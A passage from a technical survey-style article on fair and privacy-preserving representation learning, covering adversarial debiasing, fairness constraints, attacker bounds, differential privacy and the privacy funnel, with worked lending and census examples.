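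The theorem doesn't explain this success. As Liao and colleagues point out, equalised odds is defined for a specific target, so a representation trained for it is guaranteed to satisfy it only for that target. Here the target was the Charlson index, and the new classifiers predicted other things. Parity would have carried over to every task, because if Z is independent of S then so is anything computed from Z. Equalised odds also carried over here, but this is an empirical finding about one dataset, whose claim categories are presumably related to the original target.

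### An adversary that receives only the prediction

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) gave the adversary the predictor's output score but nothing from inside the network. For equalised odds, they also gave it the true label Y. Madras and colleagues observe that, with an ideal adversary, this amounts to adding the fairness gap to the ordinary loss. The method makes a single model's decisions fair, which is consistent with the poor transfer results above.

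The training step has an unusual extra term. Write g for the gradient of the prediction loss and a for the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights W. The update is

W ← W − η(g − proj_a g − αa)

where proj_a g is the part of g that lies along a. Removing it stops the prediction task from pushing the weights in a direction that helps the adversary, and the last term actively raises the adversary's loss. The convergence argument assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in its own weights and concave in the predictor's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks mostly violate this.

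They tested the equalised-odds version on Adult with a logistic regression. Their counts of correct and incorrect predictions give these rates:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| True-positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| Predicted to earn over $50,000 | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

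Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and neither remaining difference in error rates was statistically significant. The true-positive rates became equal almost entirely because the men's rate fell. The parity gap shrank from 17 points to 10. The loss did not require it to shrink further, since 30% of the men and 11% of the women in the test data actually earned that much.

Early versions often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds, until Zhang and colleagues increased α during training.

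In an artificial example, their parity version trained a predictor that used S to make its output independent of S. The input contained S and a second feature correlated with it, and the predictor gave S a negative weight just large enough to cancel the information about S in the second feature.

Both placements of the adversary are still in use. The open-source toolkit Fairlearn implements Zhang and colleagues' version, as described in its *Adversarial Mitigation* documentation. *FairITR* (2026), which learns rules for choosing patients' treatments, applies the adversary to a hidden layer.

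### Which people the adversary trains on

Changing which people are in the adversary's training sample can change the fairness definition, even if the adversary's inputs stay the same. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained an adversary on Z by gradient reversal and varied only the people in its sample. In theory, a sample with both outcomes pushes the model towards demographic parity, while a sample with only Y = 1 pushes it towards equal opportunity.

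Their experiments on the Adult dataset broadly agreed. Without an adversary, the parity gap was 0.19, the gap in true-positive rates was 0.06 and the gap in true-negative rates was 0.11. The true-positive gap shrank most when the adversary was trained on high earners, and the true-negative gap shrank most when it was trained on low earners. Training it on equal numbers of high and low earners reduced all three gaps.

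Using that last sample moves the loss from parity towards equalised odds, which is easy to miss. Suppose the lender's adversary trains on 150 people from each of the four combinations of group and outcome. Each group then makes up half of the repayers and half of the defaulters, so knowing Y no longer helps the adversary guess S. The perfect predictor would therefore incur no penalty, although its parity gap in the real population is still 0.30.

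The adversary had a much stronger and more consistent effect with equal numbers of men and women than with the natural proportions (67% men), though accuracy fell further. Beutel and colleagues also found that in most cases 500 people with known S, 1.5% of the training data, were enough for a significant effect, which is useful where labels for S are hard to get.

### Fairness constraints without an adversary

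If only the decisions matter, the lender can measure the gap and constrain it directly. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, do this with a method called exponentiated-gradient reduction. It looks for the classifier with the lowest error for which

|approval rate in group a − overall approval rate| ≤ ε, for every group a

and converts the constraints into costs that an ordinary learning algorithm can handle. A wrong decision costs 1. With two groups of equal size, approving anyone in group 0 costs an extra λ, and approving anyone in group 1 earns a refund of λ. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

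1. Train a classifier that minimises the total cost, starting with λ = 0.
2. Measure how far its approval rates violate each constraint, and add this to a running total.
3. Reset the costs, with weights that grow exponentially with those totals.
4. Stop when neither a new classifier nor new costs would change the result by much.

The output is a random choice among all the classifiers trained along the way. Suppose Y and S can both be predicted perfectly from the lender's data. When λ is below 1, the rule with the lowest loss is Ŷ = Y. When λ exceeds 1, it is to reject all of group 0 and approve all of group 1. Neither rule satisfies parity, but using the first with probability 10/13 and the second with probability 3/13 approves 46% of both groups. Real data rarely allow such perfect prediction, but this is why Agarwal and colleagues allow randomised classifiers. The equalised-odds version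 has separate penalties for each value of Y, and the perfect predictor incurs none of them.

The parameter ε bounds the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate. Two groups can therefore differ by up to 2ε, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on fairness methods. For example, the perfect predictor, with group rates of 60% and 30% and an average of 45%, passes at ε = 0.15 with a parity gap of 0.30.

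In return, the method has a guarantee that adversarial training lacks. With high probability, its error is close to the lowest that the constraints allow, and the constraints hold on new data to within a margin. This margin shrinks as each group's sample grows, typically in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. On four datasets, the method generally matched or beat three earlier approaches. It needs S only during training. The original version handles yes-or-no decisions, and *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to more than two classes.

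Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, also uses no adversary and penalises I(Ŷ;S|Y) directly, estimating it from counts in the data. This works when S and Y have a limited number of values. In tests on five datasets, the method often gave better trade-offs than adversarial methods when the permitted violation was small.

Unlike the two methods above, the one Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025) propose in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* produces a representation for others to use. It pulls the mean and variance of Z in each group towards those of a standard normal distribution. Their guarantee covers only logistic classifiers, and they acknowledge that Z may still encode S in a form such classifiers cannot use.

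### Guarantees with a stated confidence

The bound of Madras and colleagues holds for the best adversary on the true population, whereas anyone using it has a trained adversary and a finite sample. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the user choose a maximum parity gap ε and a failure probability δ. Their guarantee is

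P(no downstream model using Z has a parity gap above ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the random draw of the training data. The algorithm may also return "No Solution Found", which counts as fair. It works as follows:

1. Set aside part of the training data (10% in the experiments).
2. Use the rest to train an encoder, and then an adversary that predicts S from Z.
3. Run the adversary on the data set aside and compute a confidence interval for the difference between groups in its guesses.
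4. Release the encoder if the whole interval lies within ε of zero. Otherwise return no solution, without a second attempt on the same data, because repeated testing would invalidate the confidence level.

The guarantee limits the probability that a run releases an unfair encoder. The probability that a released encoder is unfair can be higher, because some runs release nothing. If only 20% of runs released an encoder, half of those encoders could be unfair without breaking a guarantee with δ = 0.1. In the experiments, at least 90% of runs released one, so the distinction made little difference.

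Three assumptions matter more. The data must be independent draws from the population where people will use the encoder, the sample must be large enough for a t-test, and the adversary must be the best possible one. The interval in step 3 is valid for the adversary that Luo and colleagues trained, but extending it to "no downstream model" assumes that nobody can train a better one.

Luo and colleagues repeated the training 20 times on each of three datasets with δ = 0.1, and the gap stayed within ε in at least 90% of runs. Twenty runs can test a 10% failure rate only roughly, but the comparison with other methods is still informative. The method of Madras and colleagues could meet the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. FARE, an earlier method with certificates, also stayed within the limits, but its certified bounds were often several times larger than the gap the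 user wanted.

This guarantee concerns parity for every possible use of Z, so it also limits the inference advantage. Most fairness losses promise much less.

### What the losses leave in the representation

Equalised odds allows Z to depend on S as long as the dependence runs through Y. If Z is a copy of Y, then I(S;Z|Y) = 0 and equalised odds is satisfied, but an attacker who sees Z can still identify the correct group 65% of the time. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025) therefore separately limits the correlation between Z and S.

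A loss on Ŷ constrains the representation even less, whichever definition it enforces. Suppose one unit in the lender's hidden layer records the applicant's sex, and the final layer gives that unit a weight of zero. The decisions are the same as if the unit did not exist, so neither the adversary of Zhang and colleagues nor the reduction method penalizes it. Anyone who obtains the hidden layer can read the applicant's sex from that unit, and a bank that trains a new model on the layer can use that information to discriminate.

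## Privacy losses and the attacker they assume

The shopper's problem needs a loss that covers everything an attacker could compute from Z, including from units that no decision uses. Zhao and colleagues built theirs around the inference advantage. An attacker h turns Z into a guess of 0 or 1, and

Adv = max over allowed attackers h of |P(h(Z) = 1 | S = 1) − P(h(Z) = 1 | S = 0)|

When the advantage (Adv) is 0, no attacker's guess carries any information about S. An advantage of 1 means that some attacker is always right or always wrong, and reversing a guess that is always wrong reveals S. If attackers may also reverse their guesses, the best attacker's error rates in the two groups add up to 1 − Adv, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + Adv)/2. In the population of 1,000, an attacker who sees only Y has a balanced accuracy of 65%, which corresponds to an advantage of 0.30.

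For demographic parity, Madras and colleagues' adversary maximises the same quantity, but over a different set of attackers. For fairness, the set only has to include every rule a bank might use, whereas for privacy it has to include any attack someone might try.

### Reducing the game to two entropies

Finding the classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general, even among linear classifiers, so Zhao and colleagues train with log-loss instead. With L_Y and L_S again standing for the log-losses of the task predictor and the adversary, the game is

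min over encoder and task predictor, max over adversary, of L_Y − λL_S

where λ sets how much hiding S counts relative to predicting Y. If the predictor and the adversary can be any function of Z, and the losses are averages over the whole population, the game simplifies in four steps:

1. Hold the encoder fixed and take all the people with the same representation z. If p is the true distribution of Y among them and the predictor outputs q, its average log-loss on them is H(Y|Z = z) + KL(p ‖ q).
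2. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when q = p. The best predictor therefore outputs the true probabilities, and its loss over the whole population is H(Y|Z).
3. By the same argument, the lowest loss the adversary can reach is H(S|Z). Maximising −λL_S means minimising L_S, so the adversary's best response contributes −λH(S|Z).
4. Only the encoder is left to choose:

min over encoders of H(Y|Z) − λH(S|Z)

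Since H(Y) and H(S) are fixed, this is the same as maximising I(Y;Z) − λI(S;Z).

In the lending population, an encoder that outputs Y itself scores 0 − 0.933λ, and one that outputs a constant scores 0.993 − λ. Releasing Y therefore scores better unless λ exceeds about 15, even though Y lets an attacker name the right group 65% of the time. λ doesn't specify a level of privacy, because the same value can permit very different amounts of leakage on different data.

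*RESFL* (2025), a method for training one model across many devices without pooling their data, applies the same reasoning to K groups. If the groups are equally large, the attacker's error approaches 1 − 1/K as H(S|Z) approaches its maximum.

### A lower bound on the attacker's error

Zhao and colleagues then convert the second entropy into a statement about attackers. Write H* for H(S|Z) under the optimal encoder. Any attacker who works from Z alone has

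error rate ≥ H* / (2 log₂(6/H*))

The proof starts with a variable E that records whether the guess is wrong. With two groups, the guess and E together determine S, so the entropy of S given the guess cannot exceed the entropy of E. The guess is computed from Z, so it contains no more information about S than Z does, and the entropy of E is therefore at least H*. If the error rate is e, the entropy of E is −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e), and e must be large enough for this to reach H*. No simple formula gives the smallest such e, so the last step replaces it with a simpler lower bound.

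| | H* | Published bound | Bound before the last step | Best attacker's real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups, S perfectly hidden | 1 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lending population, Z = Y | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Amazon sample, "55 or older" perfectly hidden | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

With two equal groups and perfect hiding, no attacker can do better than a coin toss, which has an error rate of 0.5, but the published bound guarantees an error rate of only 1/(2 log₂ 6), or about 0.19. Nearly all of this gap comes from the last step of the derivation. A computer can solve the previous step numerically in an instant, so there is little reason to use the weaker published bound.

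The bound is also limited because it applies to plain error, which depends on the sizes of the groups. In the last row of the table, an attacker who learns nothing from Z is wrong about only 11% of the Amazon customers.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows H* for a real dataset. Zhao and colleagues substitute the log-loss of the adversary they trained, but by step 2 above, this loss is H(S|Z) plus a KL term, so it can only be too high. Suppose Z contains S in a form that the adversary cannot decode. With two equal groups, its log-loss is then 1 bit and the formula gives a minimum error of 19%, even though a better attacker would make no errors. In the experiments, the measured errors stayed above the calculated bounds for every representation-learning method, which is reassuring about the attackers they measured but doesn't guarantee that the bounds hold for others.

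### An attacker who knows something else

The theorem requires that I(Ŝ;S|Z) = 0, meaning that once Z is known, the attacker's guess Ŝ carries no further information about S. An advertiser who has the shopper's date of birth from another website breaks this condition, and no encoder could prevent that.

Side information can also help an attacker infer S from a Z that reveals nothing about S by itself. Take the lender who satisfies demographic parity by approving 225 sure repayers in group 0 and 225 random applicants in group 1. Let Z be the lender's decision. Z is independent of S, so H* = 1 and an attacker who sees only Z can only guess. But everyone who was approved and then defaulted belongs to group 1, so an attacker who also knows Y can identify the group of about 158 people with certainty. An attacker who knew only Y would have given each of them a 36% chance of belonging to group 0.

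This attacker is plausible because the prediction vendor in Zhao and colleagues' set-up has both Z and Y. Their bound doesn't cover a vendor who uses both.

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, criticise earlier work, including Zhao and colleagues' paper, for ignoring what the target itself reveals. They compare the best possible attacker who has Z and Y with the best possible attacker who has only Y:

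P(correct guess from Z and Y) / P(correct guess from Y)

In the lending example, this ratio is 66.5% divided by 65%, or about 1.02, which again looks negligible despite the 158 exposed people. They also object that hiding one fixed attribute leaves all the others unprotected. An encoder trained to hide the shopper's age may still reveal her religion or a pregnancy. They would want the ratio to stay near 1 for every attribute, but they prove that a representation that achieves this generally can't be useful.

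Research on attribute inference attacks often makes the opposite assumption about side information. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker knows everything about a person except the sensitive attribute. For example, someone who sees a health app recommend insulin, and knows the user's age, sex and height from a public profile, might narrow down the user's body mass index. The defence ensures, with high confidence, that the prediction is the same for all inputs within a chosen distance of the true one, so the attacker cannot use it to tell those inputs apart, whatever else they know. In one experiment, the defence modestly widened the range of attribute values compatible with a prediction, from a median length of 23.50 to 29.96. The method protects a released prediction rather than a whole representation.

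### The attacker behind each loss

Choosing log-loss also assumes something about the attacker. Liao and colleagues describe four losses and the best response to each. The last column below applies them to a person who, given their representation, has a 60% chance of being in group 1. Here p is the probability the attacker assigns to the true group.

| Loss | Attacker's penalty | Best response | Answer for the 60% case |
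|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (guess − S)² | The average of S given Z | 0.6 |
| 0–1 | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | The most likely group | Group 1 |
| Log | −log p | The true probability of each group | 60% and 40% |
| α-loss | α/(α − 1) · (1 − p^(1 − 1/α)) | The true probabilities raised to the power α and rescaled | 69% and 31% for α = 2 |

The losses in the second and third rows are both limiting cases of the α-loss. It becomes log-loss as α approaches 1 and 0–1 loss as α approaches infinity, where the attacker always guesses the most likely group.

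An encoder that defeats one of these attackers may not stop another. Suppose a representation of the Amazon data picks out some customers who have a 45% chance of being 55 or older, about four times the average. An attacker minimising 0–1 loss still predicts "under 55" for everybody and is right 89% of the time, so 0–1 loss doesn't penalise the encoder for this leak, even though an advertiser selling to older people could use it. Log-loss does penalise the encoder, because the leak makes the attacker's predicted probabilities more accurate.

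Squared loss has a similar gap when S is a number, such as age in years. Suppose one value of Z covers equal numbers of customers aged 20 and 60, and another covers only customers aged 40. The average age is 40 in both cases, so an attacker trained with squared loss learns nothing from Z, even though Z shows exactly which customers are 40.

Liao and colleagues also tested an encoder against the most accurate attacker possible, which they could calculate because they generated the data from a known distribution. The data had 32 features, each normally distributed with a mean that depended on S. They trained the encoder against an ordinary neural network with log-loss and limited how much noise the encoder could add. The best attacker's accuracy was within about 0.7 percentage points of what the theoretically optimal noise would have allowed. This is good evidence that training can work on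 data this simple, but no one can calculate the best attacker for purchase histories or photographs of faces.

### Average leakage and exposed individuals

Zhao and colleagues describe their guarantee as worst-case. It holds against the strongest attacker, but only on average over the people whose data Z describes. The same is true of mutual information and every loss in the table above.

*Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) uses a "name-and-shame" release to illustrate the problem. The release publishes each person's secret with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing about them, so the mutual information is p times the entropy of the secret. For two equal groups and p = 1%, this is 0.01 bits per person, but in a population of a million the release reveals the secrets of about 10,000 people in full.

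A release that gives a faint hint about everyone, so that an attacker is right 56% of the time but never certain, also leaks about 0.01 bits. The inference advantage distinguishes the two releases, but it is higher for the one that exposes nobody (0.12) than for the one that exposes 10,000 people (0.01), which is the wrong order for anyone worried about exposure.

Differential privacy rules out name-and-shame. If two datasets differ only in one person's secret, name-and-shame can output that secret with probability p on the first dataset but never on the second, so no finite ε satisfies the definition. A common relaxation adds an allowance δ for rare failures, but δ must then be at least p. However, Zhang and Vorobeychik point out that a differentially private computation can still leak a lot on average, and the total leakage can grow with the size of the dataset.

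An alternative is to measure the leak separately for each possible output. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, define

leakage of output z = log₂ of the largest value, over groups s, of P(S = s | Z = z) / P(S = s)

A secret with three equally likely values, such as an age band, can be released in two ways that have the same average leakage on the usual measure. In the first, every output raises the probability of some band from a third to two thirds. In the second, one output in six reveals the band with certainty, which triples its probability, and the remaining outputs reveal less. The difference appears only when leakage is measured for each output separately. A designer can then limit the leakage of every output, or of all but a small fraction δ of them. This is harder to apply to a trained encoder, because it requires the true probability of each group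 given each z, which the adversary was supposed to estimate.

### Nine methods on census records and faces

Zhao and colleagues compared seven ways of producing a representation and two forms of differential privacy. Three of the seven train against an adversary: Hamm's minimax filter, maximum entropy and gradient reversal. Two others, privacy partial least squares and privacy linear discriminant analysis, use a linear transformation chosen to keep Z related to Y and unrelated to S. The last two, principal component analysis and ordinary training, are not designed to hide S.

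On Adult, the target was income and the sensitive attribute was sex, age (over 35 or not) or education (college or not). On UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 photographs, the target was gender and the sensitive attribute was age or ethnicity. Local differential privacy, linear discriminant analysis and the three adversarial methods hid the attribute most effectively. Principal component analysis and ordinary training were the least effective.

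For the adversarial methods on Adult, Zhao and colleagues also report plain accuracies. The table gives the attacker's accuracy without hiding and at λ = 1, next to the majority share, calculated from their counts:

| S | Majority share | No hiding | Minimax filter | Gradient reversal | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 67.5% | 74.1% | 66.3% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Age | 54.6% | 71.9% | 54.2% | 53.6% | 62.0% |
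| Education | 54.6% | 70.9% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 54.8% |

The minimax filter and gradient reversal reduced the attacker's accuracy on sex and age to about the majority share, and lowered accuracy on income by at most about half a point. Maximum entropy lowered it by up to 2.7 points. These small losses are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' proof that hiding S must reduce accuracy when base rates differ, because S was only partly hidden from attackers trained afterwards, which matter most.

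Plain accuracy also makes the results for sex hard to interpret, because anyone can score 67.5% by answering "man" every time. An attacker who scores 67% may have learned nothing, or may have learned something, but not enough to ever make "woman" the likelier answer. With λ = 5, maximum entropy lowered the attacker's accuracy on sex to 57%, with a standard deviation of 17 points across runs. This drop means that the attacker was badly trained in some runs, not that privacy improved.

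The differential privacy baselines also need careful reading. One added noise to each person's representation, and the other used DP-SGD, which adds noise to the gradients during training. Zhao and colleagues ran DP-SGD with little noise and with a lot. On Adult, the low-noise version had ε = 33.7, which allows one person's record to make an output about 400 trillion times more likely, so it offers almost no formal protection. The high-noise version had a strong guarantee, with ε = 0.572, or a factor of about 1.8. On UTKFace, ε was 25.7 with low noise and 2.7 with high noise.

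But even the strong guarantee covers only the people in the training data. Jin and colleagues note that DP-SGD doesn't directly limit what a prediction reveals about the person who submits a query, and the same applies to a representation.

### Differential privacy for chosen attributes

*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts differential privacy to protect only part of each record. The designer declares some features public and treats the rest as private. The paper's definition, feature differential privacy, keeps the usual inequality, with the allowance δ added to the right-hand side. In the simplest form of the definition, the inequality has to hold only when datasets D and D′ differ in one person's record and that person's public features are the same in both. For example, if purchases are public and age is private, changing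 a customer's age must barely affect the trained model, but changing her purchases may affect it a great deal.

This leads to a limit on attribute inference. Let b be the best probability of guessing the private part of a record from its public features alone. An attacker who also sees the trained model succeeds with probability at most

e^ε · b + δ

Differential privacy limits how much including any one person's record in the training data can change what an attacker learns from the model, and obfuscation offers no comparable guarantee. The limit applies to each record, not just to an average, and holds even if the attacker knows the person's public features and every other record in the dataset. It comes from the noise added in training, so it doesn't depend on how good a trained adversary was. A company that trains several models on the same records can also calculate the combined guarantee.

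The limit is more useful when the secret is hard to guess. If the secret is a car's number plate with a million equally likely values, ε = 8 raises the attacker's chance of guessing it from one in a million to at most about 0.3%, ignoring δ. For an attribute with two equally likely values, the limit at ε = 8 is far above 1, so it rules out nothing. Keeping the attacker's chance of guessing that attribute to about 55% requires an ε of about 0.1.

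The practical advantage is that training needs less noise. Mahloujifar and colleagues split the loss into a part that depends only on public features and a remainder, then add enough noise to hide each person's contribution to the remainder. They draw separate random batches for the two parts because a shared batch would reveal which records it contained and weaken the privacy guarantee.

In one experiment, image generators were trained on photographs of animal faces, with a blurred version of each photograph as the public feature. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. At ε = 8, FID was 286.7 with ordinary differential privacy and 101.9 with the new method. It was 149.1 when training on the blurred images alone and 25.2 when training without any privacy. On a dataset of purchases, making the label and 100 of the 600 features public raised accuracy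 by 10 to 20 percentage points.

The definition does not protect the public features. Mahloujifar and colleagues warn that these features can identify a person, much as a distinctive car can identify its owner without the number plate, and that the definition does not necessarily prevent an attacker from finding out whether someone's record was in the training data.

The main limitation for the shopper is that b already includes everything her purchases reveal about her age. Feature differential privacy could have protected the ages that the volunteers stated in the survey, but it would not have prevented a classifier trained on their answers from inferring the shopper's age. Ordinary differential privacy has the same limitation, which *RAPID* (2026) also points out in proposing a way to measure attribute inference from synthetic data.

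## What the representation must keep, and the cost in accuracy

A constant representation would hide the shopper's age perfectly but be useless, so every objective also needs a term for what Z must keep. Privacy researchers often want Z to keep as much of X as possible, because they don't know what the recipient will use it for. Fairness researchers usually know the target Y and want Z to keep what predicts it. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2020) distinguishes the two fields in this way.

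Fairness work usually assumes a known prediction task and privacy work usually does not, but there are exceptions on both sides. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) aims for fair representations that suit any later task. Zhao and colleagues describe a privacy setting in which a prediction vendor has a known target. *Bottlenecks CLUB* (Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues, 2022) covers both cases with one framework, which keeps information about either a chosen attribute or X itself.

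### The privacy funnel and the fairness bottleneck

The best-known version of the privacy problem is the privacy funnel, where the goal is to find a Z with small I(S;Z) and large I(X;Z). *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (2014) presents it as the reverse of an older method, the information bottleneck, which compresses X while keeping the information X carries about a second variable.

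*Bottleneck Problems* (2020) uses the term "perfect privacy" for the case where I(S;Z) is zero and I(X;Z) is not. This isn't always possible. Suppose a credit bureau's record of each of the 1,000 applicants consisted of Y alone, and the bureau released some value z with probability a for people who repay and b for people who don't. Then z would appear for a share 0.6a + 0.4b of group 0 and 0.3a + 0.7b of group 1. For Z to reveal nothing about S, these shares must be equal for every z. That requires a = b each time, which makes Z independent of Y as well.

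Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues change what counts as useful. In their version, Z gets credit only for information that S doesn't already supply:

- Privacy: minimise I(S;Z), subject to I(X;Z|S) ≥ r
- Fairness: minimise I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S,Y), subject to I(Y;Z|S) ≥ r

I(X;Z|S) is how much Z reveals about X to someone who already knows S. The extra term in the fairness problem penalises information about X that has no bearing on Y. Four steps bring the two problems into the same form:

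1. Replace each constraint with a reward of weight λ. The privacy problem becomes I(S;Z) − λI(X;Z|S), and the fairness problem becomes I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S,Y) − λI(Y;Z|S).
2. The encoder receives only X, so everything Z reveals about S or Y comes through X. The chain rule for mutual information then splits I(X;Z) in two ways: I(X;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S), and I(X;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(Y;Z|S) + I(X;Z|S,Y).
3. Use these to replace the penalised terms. In the privacy problem, I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S). In the fairness problem, I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S,Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z|S).
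4. Collect the terms, and write γ for 1 + λ in the privacy problem and β for 1 + λ in the fairness problem:

- Privacy: minimise I(X;Z) − γI(X;Z|S)
- Fairness: minimise I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z|S)

These weights are unrelated to the γ and β in Edwards and Storkey's loss. Both objectives penalize all the information in Z, then give the useful part a reward larger than its penalty. Information about S receives only the penalty.

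A small example shows how differently they behave. Suppose each applicant's record holds two facts: whether the person will repay, and whether they own a dog, which is true of half the people in every combination of group and outcome. With γ = β = 2, the objectives take these values, where lower is better:

| Z contains | I(S;Z) in bits | Privacy objective | Fairness objective |
|---|---|---|---|
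| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog ownership | 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Repayment | 0.067 | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| Both | 0.067 | −1.86 | 0.14 |

Releasing the whole record is best for privacy, while releasing repayment alone is best for fairness. The fairness objective removes dog ownership, even though it reveals nothing about the group, because it doesn't help predict Y. Adversarial fairness training usually doesn't penalize irrelevant information, so it may leave it in.

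The weight γ also sets how much leakage the privacy objective allows. At γ = 1 the objective equals I(S;Z), so a constant scores the same as a detailed representation that is independent of S. As γ grows, keeping X matters more relative to limiting leakage. In the original funnel, which minimises I(S;Z) − αI(X;Z), the corresponding weight is α = (γ − 1)/γ. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that setting α to 1 or more in the original gives no protection, because at α = 1 the objective reduces to −I(X;Z|S), which doesn't penalise leakage. Their version keeps α below 1 for any finite γ.

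### What the decoder must output

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real data, so Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues train on bounds. Their encoder computes a point from X and adds Gaussian noise to it. The KL divergence between the resulting distribution of Z and a standard normal distribution gives an upper bound on I(X;Z). A decoder supplies the other term, because the lower its log-loss, the more useful information Z must contain. The privacy loss is

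average KL divergence + γ × (decoder's log-loss for X, given Z and S)

and the fairness loss is

average KL divergence + β × (decoder's log-loss for Y, given Z and S)

In code, the privacy and fairness methods differ in what the decoder must output. For the Adult census data, both decoders had one hidden layer of 100 units and took Z and S as inputs. The privacy decoder had 121 outputs, enough to rebuild the whole census record, and the fairness decoder had one, the probability of a high income. For COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants with reoffending as the target, the privacy decoder had 19 outputs and the fairness decoder had one.

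Neither version uses an adversary. Training encourages the encoder to drop S because the decoder already receives it, so storing S in Z would add to the KL term without improving the decoder's output. Anyone who already uses a variational autoencoder, a common type of network for compressing and rebuilding data, only has to add S as an input to the decoder.

Machado de Freitas and Geiger (2022) point out in *FUNCK* that a representation that works well for a decoder with access to S may not work for a user without it. In the lending population, suppose X reveals both S and Y, and the encoder sets Z = Y for group 0 and Z = 1 − Y for group 1. Then Z is 1 for 60% of group 0 and 70% of group 1, and it leaks only 0.008 bits about S, compared with 0.067 bits for Y. A decoder that knows S recovers Y without error, so Z scores better than Y on the fairness objective. But Z doesn't help a bank that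 doesn't know S. Of the 650 people with Z = 1, 350 default, and of the 350 with Z = 0, 200 default, so the bank's most accurate rule is to refuse everybody, whatever the value of Z.

A US lender couldn't legally use sex as an input to its decisions. As a workaround, Machado de Freitas and Geiger kept the trained predictor but entered S = ½ for every person. This seemed to consistently lower the parity gap while keeping the accuracy, compared with entering the true value.

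They also trained more than 6,000 models to compare this family of objectives on four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. The fairness bottleneck had the smallest parity gap on most of them, but its representations lost most of the information about X. The privacy funnel kept X but leaked more about S. Machado de Freitas and Geiger call this unsurprising, since X is usually a long record that predicts S better than Y does. In the lending population, a Z that keeps only Y leaks at most 0.067 bits about S, whereas one that keeps all of X leaks everything X reveals about S, possibly the full 1 bit.

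Their own proposal rewards both kinds of usefulness:

minimise I(S;Z) − γI(X;Z|S) − βI(Y;Z|S)

This method suits a data owner who has one task in mind and expects others later. It can also learn from records without Y by setting β = 0 for them. On a Dutch census dataset, training with a few labelled examples per class gave better accuracy on the target than training without Y, and the representation stayed about as invariant to S.

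### A limit on how much the data may change

In all these objectives, weights decide how much of X survives, and the designer learns the answer only after training. Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, set the amount in advance. Their Z has the same format as X, such as another census record or another photograph, and the problem is

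min over encoder, max over adversary, of −(adversary's loss), subject to average d(Z, X) ≤ D

where d measures the distortion, for example the squared distance between Z and X. There is no Y in the formula. The paper shares authors with the work by Liao and colleagues on the attacker behind each loss, and it uses the same range of losses for the adversary.

Ordinary gradient training can't enforce a hard limit directly, so Kairouz and colleagues add a penalty to the encoder's loss:

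ρ · max(0, average distortion − D)²

The penalty is zero while the distortion stays within D, so the encoder can use all of the allowed distortion to confuse the adversary. As training goes on, ρ rises and increases the penalty for exceeding D.

For normally distributed data with independent features, they derive the best way to spend it on noise. If a feature averages +μ in one group and −μ in the other, with variance σ² in both, the optimal noise has variance

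max(0, c|μ| − σ²)

with c chosen so that the total equals D. Take two features with σ² = 1, one with μ = 2 and the other with μ = 0.5. Up to D = 3, all the noise goes into the first feature. At D = 8, the first gets 7 and the second gets 1. With two equal groups, the best attacker's accuracy falls from 98% without noise to 87% at D = 3 and 79% at D = 8. The returns diminish quickly, even with noise placed as well as possible.

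A distortion limit keeps Z close to X, but that doesn't guarantee that Z is useful. Squared distance treats a change to the one column a bank needs the same as a change to a column nobody will use. On Adult, Kairouz and colleagues reduced an attacker's accuracy on gender from about 85% to 66%, the share of men in the test data. The parity gap for income predictions fell from 0.20 to nearly zero, with income accuracy of at least 79%, compared with 84.5% on the original data. Always predicting a low income is already right for about 75% of people in Adult, so more than half of the improvement over that guess may have been lost.

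Leaving the task open also reduced accuracy. At a parity gap of 0.06, the method of Madras and colleagues, which trains specifically to predict income, was 2.5 percentage points more accurate. Hiding family relationship as well as gender lowered income accuracy by up to 3 further points at the same level of protection for gender.

### The cost of demographic parity

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable whatever the method. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that any predictor satisfying demographic parity has

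Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |base rate of group 0 − base rate of group 1|

where Err₀ and Err₁ are the error rates within the two groups. The proof is short:

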